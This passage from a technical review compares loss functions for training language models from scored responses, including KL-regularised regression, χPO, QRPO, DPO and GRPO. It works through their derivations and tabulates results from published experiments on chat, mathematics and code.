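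In a grid world with four rewarded corners, models trained with the forward-KL loss found all four, while those trained with the Pearson loss got stuck on the first corner they reached. Fawkes and Hartford also trained language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, using samples 50 steps old and three runs per setting. Without clipping or importance weights, the losses showed the same trade-off between reward and variety. A heavily tuned PPO baseline gave inconsistent results across models.

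The labels are less exact in the language-model experiment. Fawkes and Hartford apply the loss to βΔ instead of Δ to avoid very large exponents at small β. In their family, a parameter of 0 stands for forward KL and 1 for reverse KL, and it follows from their correspondence that this rescaling moves 0 to 1 − β. At β = 0.005, their example of a small β, the "forward KL" loss therefore corresponds to a parameter of 0.995. The difference from 1 still matters because Δ can be in the hundreds at such a small β, but the loss no longer has the gradient of forward KL to the usual target.

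### Completing the square

Many reinforcement learning methods don't present their loss as a regression. They maximise an advantage-weighted log-likelihood with a squared penalty for leaving the reference policy. Writing ℓ for the log-ratio and A for the advantage, each response contributes

A log π(y|x) − (β/2) ℓ².

Since log π = ℓ + log π₀, completing the square turns this into

−(1/(2β)) (βℓ − A)² + A²/(2β) + A log π₀(y|x).

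Only the first term depends on the policy, so maximising the expression is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between βℓ and A. With A = r − V(x), this is DRO's loss. A*-PO and OAPL use the same loss but replace V(x) with a sampled estimate of it, and the Kimi team replaces V(x) with the average reward.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, use this equivalence to work out which policy such training aims at when the advantage isn't exact. Let ρ = π/π₀ for samples from the reference policy, which in their setting is the older policy that generated the data. The probabilities must add up to one, so the average of ρ over those samples must be 1. Adding this constraint with a multiplier βτ and setting the derivative to zero gives

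log ρ + τρ = A/β.

If τ is zero, ρ is exp(A/β) and the policy is the usual target. If τ is positive, the extra term limits ρ for responses with large advantages, so that it grows roughly in proportion to A/β instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism, a reinforcement learning term for distrusting high estimates that rest on little data. If τ is negative, ρ exceeds exp(A/β) and can become extremely sensitive to small errors in the advantage.

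The sign of τ depends on the baseline b. τ is positive when the average of exp(A/β) is above 1. For A = r − b, this happens when b is below the soft value. This is the same distortion that a wrong value caused in DRO. The average reward is always at or below the soft value, so using it as the baseline makes training pessimistic. Sakhi and colleagues recommend an even lower baseline, the average reward minus β, which guarantees that τ is at least 1.

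In the toy case, the effect on the final policy is large:

| Temperature | Baseline | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | Soft value, 1.55 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 |
| β = 1 | Average reward, 1.0 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.330 | 0.300 | 1.80 |
| β = 1 | Average reward minus β, 0 | 0.218 | 0.284 | 0.292 | 0.205 | 1.48 |
| β = 0.1 | Soft value, 2.77 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
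| β = 0.1 | Average reward, 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.454 | 0.457 | 2.37 |
| β = 0.1 | Average reward minus β, 0.9 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.447 | 0.429 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.1, the usual target puts almost all its probability on D, whereas both lower baselines leave C and D about equally likely. A method that uses the average reward with a tiny β therefore favors the highest-scoring response much less strongly than its β suggests. If the rewards are exact, this only lowers the expected reward, but it can help if D's high score might be a mistake.

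### Why OAPL needs two temperatures

The same analysis offers an explanation for why OAPL uses one temperature to estimate the value and a much smaller one in the loss. With a single temperature, each response's reward is included in the value estimate it is compared with. Sakhi and colleagues show that averaging over all possible groups then makes τ negative. A high temperature in the value estimate brings it close to the group's average reward, which makes τ positive again.

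τ can be negative without training overshooting the true target. For groups of two in the toy case at β = 1, the averaged advantages are −0.71, −0.12, 0.28 and 0.50, much closer together than the correct ones, which range from −1.55 to 1.45. τ is about −0.09, and D ends with a probability of only 0.20. The policy is more aggressive than the exponential of these compressed advantages, but far less aggressive than π⋆.

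Sakhi and colleagues tested their baseline on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with four responses per problem. With samples 32 steps old, their method trained stably at β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL's variety and reward collapsed at the smaller values. Their method also held up better with samples 128 and 256 steps old. But they ran OAPL with a single temperature throughout, so the experiment doesn't test OAPL as its developers run it.

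The different optima probably can't explain the whole result either. Rewards in mathematics are usually binary, based on whether the answer is correct. Suppose the older policy solves a problem a quarter of the time and β is 0.01 or less. All three baselines in the table then lead to almost the same ideal policy, which makes every correct response four times as likely as under the older policy and gives incorrect ones negligible probability. The baselines still produce different updates during training, and they matter more when a model can move probability to text outside the data.

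### Getting the value without a group

Zhang's paper, published in September 2026 and revised in October, uses the first section's formula for a policy's shortfall, applied to the reference policy:

V(x) = E₀[ r(x,y) ] + β KL(π₀‖π⋆).

An average-reward baseline leaves out the KL term. Since π⋆ is unknown, Zhang substitutes the current policy, which gives the best-fitting value at each stage of training and the correct value at the end. For whole responses, this still requires averaging over several responses to the same prompt.

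Zhang's KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) avoids this by applying the regression to each token. It fits the token's advantage, which is how much choosing that token raises the expected final reward under the policy that generated the data. Advantages average zero at each position, so only the KL term remains, which can be computed from the two models' next-token probabilities. Zhang proves that one response per prompt then gives an unbiased gradient without a value network, even if the model calls tools with random results.

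However, the token-level method has a different target policy. Suppose A and D begin with "Maybe" while B and C begin with "Sure". After "Maybe", the reference policy usually continues with A, so that opening has an average reward of 0.6, compared with 1.4 for "Sure". KLPO's target is based on these averages and gives D a probability of 0.26. The usual target gives D a probability of 0.43, because it accounts for the improved policy choosing D more often after "Maybe". Zhang's paper contains only theory, so it is unknown how much this difference matters in real training.

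### Responses missing from the data

A dataset can't cover every possible response to a prompt, and no loss can make up for a missing score. Suppose the toy data contains A, B and C but not D. D's target probability is 0.43 if its true reward is 3, but 0.002 if its true reward is −3. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any method that learns only from it must produce the same policy.

The exact soft value would determine D's probability, but only because it already includes D's reward. Zhang shows that, with the exact value, the probability of a single missing response follows from the others, but if two or more are missing, only their total probability is fixed. With a fitted value, even one missing response leaves the policy undetermined. For a language model, the remaining probabilities depend on how the network generalises from scored text.

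### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

Coverage also matters for the rewards when they come from a trained model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study over-optimisation, in which a policy's measured reward keeps rising while its true quality falls. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this, because KL divergence doesn't track how much a reward model's errors can grow as the policy changes.

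Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error ε over responses from the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average absolute error under another policy π to

√C × ε, where C = E[ π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) ] for y drawn from π.

C is called the coverage coefficient, and C − 1 is the usual chi-squared divergence (Huang and colleagues define it as half of that). If a policy gives a tenth of its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, its KL divergence is only about 1.06, but C is about 10,000. A reward model that overrates only that response, by one point, has an ε of only 0.001, but the error raises the policy's measured reward by 0.1.

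The KL-regularised optimum would increase the probability of the mistakenly rewarded response much more. If the mistaken reward is 1, every other reward is 0 and β = 0.05, the exponential factor is exp(20), and the response's probability rises from one in a million to 99.8%.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The best policy then satisfies log ρ + ρ = (r − c)/β, where c is a constant for each prompt. As a result, no response can become more than roughly 1 + R/β times as likely, where R is the range of the rewards. In the same example, the response becomes about 18 times as likely but remains very rare.

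Their own illustration combines a mistaken reward with missing data. Response a₀ is worth 0.5 and makes up half the reference policy's output. Either a₁ or a₂ is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and both are so rare that a small dataset may contain neither. In that case, the reward model's scores for them are guesses. With reference probabilities of 0.05 for each and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised policy produces the worthless response 94% of the time if the guess is wrong. With the chi-squared penalty, the policy produces it 26% of the time and a₀ 72% of the time.

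The resulting method, χPO, replaces log ρ in DPO with ρ + log ρ. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of preference pairs χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on that policy's coverage coefficient. For DPO, that number generally depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

They tested χPO on summarisation with Pythia-1B, a model from 2023. The table shows win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge:

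| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more tolerant of long training and a small β. But the same β gives it a stronger penalty than DPO, so part of that tolerance is simply stronger regularisation. At each method's best setting in the table, the difference is within the error.

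### What carries over to scores

The proof for χPO assumes pairs of responses from the reference policy, with labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't cover InfoNCA, NCA or DRO, or a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The inequality for reward errors doesn't use preferences, so it applies more generally, whenever a reward model that is accurate on reference samples scores responses from a different policy. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that uses such a reward model directly and maximises the average of r − βρ.

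If a verifier checks every response correctly, its rewards contain no errors to exploit. The inequality is then no reason for extra caution about the responses the verifier has scored, but a fixed dataset still leaves other responses unscored.

Regression with a low baseline already includes some of this protection. When τ = 1, the policy that Sakhi and colleagues derive matches the optimum under equal KL and chi-squared penalties. Other positive values of τ make the chi-squared penalty weaker or stronger. The equivalence assumes that the reference samples cover every response and that the policy can represent any distribution, so it doesn't extend χPO's guarantee to a language model trained on a finite set of scores.

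## Comparisons on chat, mathematics and code

Several results in earlier sections come from comparisons that trained the methods under different conditions. DRO learned from graded scores while KTO learned from yes-or-no labels, and the OREO experiments used a learning rate for KTO well below the recommended one. A difference in results can be attributed to the loss alone only if every method has the same prompts, responses, scorer, starting model, number of gradient steps and tuning budget.

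The tuning budget is the easiest of these to get wrong, because the same β has different effects in different losses. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, added an adjustable β to a preference loss that had none. Tuning it raised the win rate on a summarisation task by 43 points, more than almost any gap between losses in the studies below. A fair test therefore tunes each loss separately, with an equal search over settings.

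### Chat with a shared reward model

The QRPO paper comes closest to this standard for scored responses. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four losses: QRPO, REBEL, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference policy. For each loss, 216 of the models came from combining two starting models (a supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct), two datasets (UltraFeedback and Magpie-Air), six sources of training responses, and nine settings of learning rate and β. The other nine came from the coding experiment.

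The six data sources matter because a loss might do well on only one kind of data. Training used the dataset's own responses, the best and worst of six samples from the starting model, or two of the model's samples chosen at random. Each option was used with and without an extra round of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses.

The same reward model, ArmoRM, scored responses for QRPO and REBEL and ranked the two responses in each of the starting model's pairs for DPO and SimPO. It had also ranked the original pairs in Magpie-Air, but not those in UltraFeedback. QRPO applied its loss to each response in a pair separately, so all four methods trained on the same number of responses in the same number of steps. Half of the held-out prompts were used to choose the best model, and the other half to report its reward.

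The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an AI judge compares each answer with GPT-4's. Each cell lists the win rate adjusted for answer length, followed by the unadjusted rate.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 / 10.8 | 18.1 / 10.8 | 27.6 / 21.6 | 27.2 / 21.4 |
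| Supervised, preferred responses | 23.0 / 20.6 | 9.8 / 7.5 | 25.3 / 26.2 | 13.4 / 10.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 / 53.7 | 39.4 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 49.8 | 38.8 / 39.0 |
| SimPO | 49.2 / 49.6 | 47.0 / 39.2 | 44.0 / 49.9 | 38.8 / 34.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 / 45.5 | 39.5 / 37.8 | 40.7 / 46.5 | 31.5 / 35.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 / 56.5 | 49.8 / 65.6 | 44.4 / 46.6 | 38.8 / 36.7 |

QRPO has the highest win rates in both Llama columns. On Mistral, it leads only on the length-adjusted win rate for Magpie-Air, by 0.4 points, and ties with DPO and SimPO on the length-adjusted rate for UltraFeedback. When the reward model's scores are included, QRPO leads on six of eight Llama measures but only one of eight Mistral measures.

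The paper's error bars come from sampling three times from each chosen model, because retraining would have taken too much compute. They therefore leave out the variation between training runs, which could easily account for the smaller differences in the results.

The results also don't show that QRPO wins because it keeps the size of the scores. REBEL keeps their size too, since it trains on score differences, yet its length-adjusted win rate is below DPO's in three of the four columns. On Magpie-Air, QRPO's rewards were only 0 or 1. A fixed target for each response may matter more than a finely graded score. REBEL's results may also reflect the search over β, which tried only three values, each 100 times the last.

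The source of the responses had a large effect on the results. UltraFeedback's preferred responses are often worse than what these models already write, so imitating them roughly halved the length-adjusted win rates. Most of the losses did best on UltraFeedback with the model's own responses instead of the dataset's. On Magpie-Air, where a stronger model had written the responses, most did best with the original responses.

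### The length-bias test

Preference training tends to make models verbose, and length-adjusted win rates correct for this only at evaluation. Matrenok and colleagues tested the policies themselves for this tendency. They had the best Llama model for each loss on Magpie-Air answer the test prompts, measured each answer's length relative to the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and compared this relative length with the answer's log-ratio. Up to scale and a constant for each prompt, the log-ratio is the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal, so a positive correlation with length means that the policy has in effect learned a reward that increases with length.

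Log-ratios rose with length under DPO and just as steeply under SimPO, although SimPO's answers were shorter on average. They showed almost no trend with length under QRPO and REBEL.

The likely reason is that ArmoRM's training included a correction for length, and turning its scores into pairs can undo that correction. Suppose a longer answer scores 0.1 points higher than a shorter one on three prompts and 0.3 points lower on a fourth. The average difference is zero, but the longer answer wins three times out of four, so a model trained only on which answer won learns that longer is better. If length were the only feature available, DPO would fit a gap of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the longer answer, while a regression on the score differences would fit a gap of zero.

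Matrenok and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture. It fits REBEL better than it fits QRPO, because QRPO used a single reference sample on Magpie-Air, which also discarded the margins. A policy with no such correlation can still write long answers. The Llama model trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback has a raw win rate 16 points above its length-adjusted win rate, which suggests that its answers were much longer than GPT-4's.

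### Code with graded test results

Programming exercises supply a score without a reward model. Matrenok and colleagues used about 2,600 LeetCode problems for training, each with up to 100 tests, and took the share of tests passed as the reward. The Llama model wrote 20 programs per problem, which they grouped into ten random pairs. Using the same share as the measure of success, the results on held-out problems were:

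| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Supervised, correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

QRPO's lead over DPO is 2.5 points on a test set of about 114 problems, equivalent to fully solving roughly three more. DPO again did better than REBEL, so the ranking still doesn't match how much score information each method receives. The supervised baseline was trained on the dataset's reference solutions rather than the model's own successful programs, so its failure is only weak evidence about filtered fine-tuning. Programs receive partial credit, so one that fails one test in a hundred still earns 0.99, and the figures are not the share of problems solved. Partial credit suits QRPO's theory, which assumes nearly continuous rewards, but it also avoids penalising programs for edge cases that the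 problem statement leaves unclear.

### Six losses on one set of solutions

*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares six losses on the same stored solutions to mathematics problems. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. Training changed only small adapter matrices in the attention layers of the student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

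The losses were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning, DFT, DPO, a reward-weighted likelihood called RIFT, and an offline version of GRPO, which multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward minus the group average, plus 0.1.

Five of the losses scored between 87.3% and 88.2% on GSM8K, with no significant differences among them, while DPO scored 93.5%. That looks like a clear win for DPO until one adds the untrained model, which Nikolich and colleagues did in a second set of measurements:

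| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.0% | 16.7% |
| DPO | 94.2% | 13.3% |
| Online DAPO | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| Online GRPO | 93.7% | 20.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.6% | 6.7% |
| Offline GRPO | 87.3% | 6.7% |

DPO avoided the damage that imitating the teacher did to an already well-trained model, but it didn't improve the model's grade-school mathematics. The competition scores are too noisy to support a conclusion, since AIME has 30 problems and DPO's result fell from nine correct answers in the first set of measurements to four in the second.

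DPO's training data and learning rate also differed from those of the other losses. DPO needs a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and used only about 1,800 such pairs, while the other losses used about 75,000 solutions. At the reported checkpoint, after 1,000 steps of 32 examples, DPO would have gone through its data about 18 times and the other losses less than once. DPO's learning rate was a tenth of theirs, because training diverged at higher rates. Either difference could explain why the model changed so little.

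The small number of pairs may also explain why the likelihood losses give similar results. If most problems had four correct solutions, filtering removed little and reward weighting changed little. Offline GRPO gives each solution in an all-correct group a weight of only 0.1. In a group with three correct solutions and one wrong one, each correct solution gets 0.35 and the wrong one gets −0.65, so the few mixed groups count for much more.

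The changes to the model's weights fit this reading. Nikolich and colleagues compared these changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The changes from supervised fine-tuning, filtered fine-tuning and RIFT had similarities of about 0.97 with one another. Similarity to supervised fine-tuning was about 0.74 for offline GRPO, 0.57 for DFT and 0.06 for DPO.

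Similarity can be low even when two losses have the same effect on a model. Two models trained with the same loss from different random adapters were functionally equivalent, but their similarity was only 0.07 to 0.36. Changing the learning rate tenfold lowered similarity to about 0.55. The finding that filtering and reward weighting barely change supervised fine-tuning on this data is therefore more secure than the finding that DPO works in a separate part of the network.

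Online GRPO's similarity to supervised fine-tuning was 0.025, far below offline GRPO's. The gap suggests that part of the agreement among the offline losses comes from training on the same solutions, although the two versions of GRPO differ in more than their data.

### How much the loss matters

Many differences between losses shrink with careful tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight preference losses, searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, seven of the eight losses gave win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. On UltraFeedback with the same model, no loss was consistently best.

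With Llama 3.1 8B, the four losses that depend only on the gap between two responses' scores reached 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The four that also depend on each response's absolute score reached 13.5% to 17.3%. DPO, in the first group, reached 19.0%, and NCA, in the second, reached 15.1%. The first group also did better than the second with Mistral 7B. On mathematics with Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap-based losses matched or beat the others.

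Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that absolute losses waste capacity. Once a pair is in the right order, a loss like NCA still pushes the winner and loser towards particular levels, which uses capacity that could have gone to pairs the model gets wrong. The same pressure stops good responses from losing probability, which is the reason for using NCA. These effects work against each other, which may be why NCA clearly beat DPO in the mathematics experiments by NCA's developers but lost here.

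All these experiments used pairs with a winner and a loser, so they don't test losses that use graded scores. They do show that the rest of the training procedure matters. For ORPO, one of the gap-based losses, separating supervised fine-tuning from preference training raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reaches a similar conclusion from about 240 training runs on GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 models. At 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, none of 19 DPO variants was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. This does not prove that the variants perform equally. The best one was 4.1 points ahead of DPO, whose own runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

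Li used one learning rate and β = 0.1 for almost everything, so the methods shared settings but were not necessarily equally well tuned. SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters, 11.5 points behind DPO, and first at 7 billion. Matrenok and colleagues searched β values from 2 to 10 for SimPO, as its developers recommend. At β = 0.1, SimPO's sigmoid hardly responds to the gap between two responses, so training keeps pushing them apart almost as strongly after the pair is in the right order. SimPO's change in rank may therefore reflect an unsuitable β as much as model size.

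Answer format also inflates the differences. Li's untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the answer could appear anywhere in the text, but 10.7% when it had to be in the expected format. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

### Tests against online reinforcement learning

Li's experiments include one of the few direct comparisons between GRPO, which trains online, and a loss for single responses. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, supervised fine-tuning 54.4%, KTO 51.2% and DPO 49.1%. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%, below all the other methods. Li didn't run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters.

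Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, compared a weighted likelihood with GRPO on mathematics questions with checkable answers. The model attempts each question twice, and the method multiplies the loss on an expert's solution by the share of failed attempts. This isn't quite reward-weighted likelihood, because the weight measures the difficulty of the question rather than the quality of the response. But it reproduces a useful feature of GRPO with little compute, since questions the model always gets right have a weight of zero and so drop out of training.

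| Method | 0.6B, MATH-500 | 0.6B, GPQA Diamond | 1.7B, MATH-500 | 1.7B, GPQA Diamond | 1.7B, AMC 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.0% | 14.1% | 56.4% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.2% | 15.7% | 52.2% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Weighted by failure rate | 24.2% | 20.2% | 57.4% | 26.3% | 17.8% |
| GRPO | 36.2% | 26.8% | 59.4% | 28.8% | 13.1% |

GRPO is ahead on the two larger benchmarks, but it sampled eight solutions per question instead of two. On small competition sets such as AMC 2024, the leading method varies from set to set. As in the six-loss study, plain imitation of expert solutions made the 1.7-billion-parameter model worse, and the weighting prevented this.

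The squared losses have done better against GRPO. A*-PO roughly matched GRPO's accuracy in about half the time, and OAPL beat it on competition mathematics. However, both methods used fresh or regularly refreshed samples.

A test from the developers of Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, isolates the effect of fresh samples more directly. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they trained one 8-billion-parameter checkpoint in several ways and measured how well it followed instructions that a program can check:

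| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| DPO on stored responses | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| DPO on fresh responses | 86.1% | 81.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkers | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, then DPO on fresh responses | 89.6% | 84.5% |

DPO with fresh samples and an AI judge roughly matched reinforcement learning with programmed checks, even on a task where such checks are possible. DPO with stored responses from 24 other models barely changed the IFEval score. The two DPO runs also used different judges, but the results are consistent with other comparisons, in which the source of the responses often matters more than the loss function.

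### Use in large training runs

Developers of large models use losses of this family. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the squared log-ratio loss with an estimated baseline to Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2, two models from 2025. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent trained with OAPL on several tasks at once. Its developers report that, on their own benchmark, it trades off quality against cost and speed better than the latest Claude and GPT models. Synthetic training data and extra computation at test time also contributed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

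The theory of Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggests that the squared loss may not be the main reason such training works. They measure a model's coverage by how many samples it needs, on average, to produce a best possible response. In one constructed example, the starting model needs at most six samples, but REINFORCE still drives the best response's probability almost to zero at first, even while the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially many steps to recover. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep that probability from falling almost to zero.

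Regularly resetting the reference policy to the latest model prevents it, because each round can then use a strong penalty and take a small, safe step. For a simplified model with fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that the Kimi loss, an on-policy version of REBEL and a version of PPO all avoid the exponential scaling if they reset the reference. The Kimi models used such resets, but A*-PO keeps its reference fixed, so the result doesn't cover it.

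The Apertus models are the clearest case of a developer using a scored-response loss for chat and later replacing it. *Apertus* (2025) used a length-normalised version of QRPO. The team sampled ten responses to each prompt from the reference policy and used them as training data and to estimate the quantiles. If no scores tied, a response's reward was therefore its rank among the ten, divided by ten. QRPO and Apertus were both developed within the Swiss AI Initiative, so this was not an independent adoption.

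*Apertus 1.5* uses DPO instead. The team still collects graded scores, but keeps only the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt as a pair. For the stored data, each score is the average of a judge's ratings for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The 8-billion-parameter model trains only on fresh pairs. The 70-billion-parameter model trains on stored pairs first, because fresh pairs alone led to short, brittle answers. The switch shows that a team with graded scores and experience of using them directly can still prefer pairs, but it is not a controlled test of QRPO against DPO, because the data, judge and base model all changed between releases.

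### Learned scorers and checkable answers

In several chat experiments where reward models or AI judges supplied the scores, loss functions for scored responses matched or beat DPO, but another AI model usually judged the results. Evaluation is more trustworthy on tasks with checkable answers, but the rewards there are mostly 0 or 1, so these experiments provide little evidence about graded scores. LeetCode is an exception because its rewards are graded and don't come from a model's predictions.

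The table lists the main methods that published experiments have tested against each objective:

| Objective | Scores from a reward model or AI judge | Checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted or filtered likelihood | DPO, RLOO | DPO, KTO, GRPO |
| InfoNCA | DPO, NCA | Only for related ranking losses: GRPO, DAPO |
| NCA | DPO, InfoNCA, PRO | DPO |
| DRO | KTO, RPO | Only for related losses: GRPO, PPO, DPO |
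| REBEL | DPO, PPO, QRPO | DPO, QRPO, PPO, GRPO |
| QRPO | DPO, SimPO, REBEL | DPO, SimPO, REBEL |
| Squared loss with a sampled value | – | PPO, GRPO, REBEL |

No published test appears to compare InfoNCA or NCA with DRO, REBEL or QRPO on the same graded scores, so the choice between classification and regression rests on theory and indirect comparisons. There also seems to be no direct comparison of DRO and QRPO, the two regression methods that can train on one scored response per prompt. Matrenok and colleagues left DRO out of their experiments because it needs a second network and has no open implementation, and they say that how QRPO compares with GRPO is an open question.
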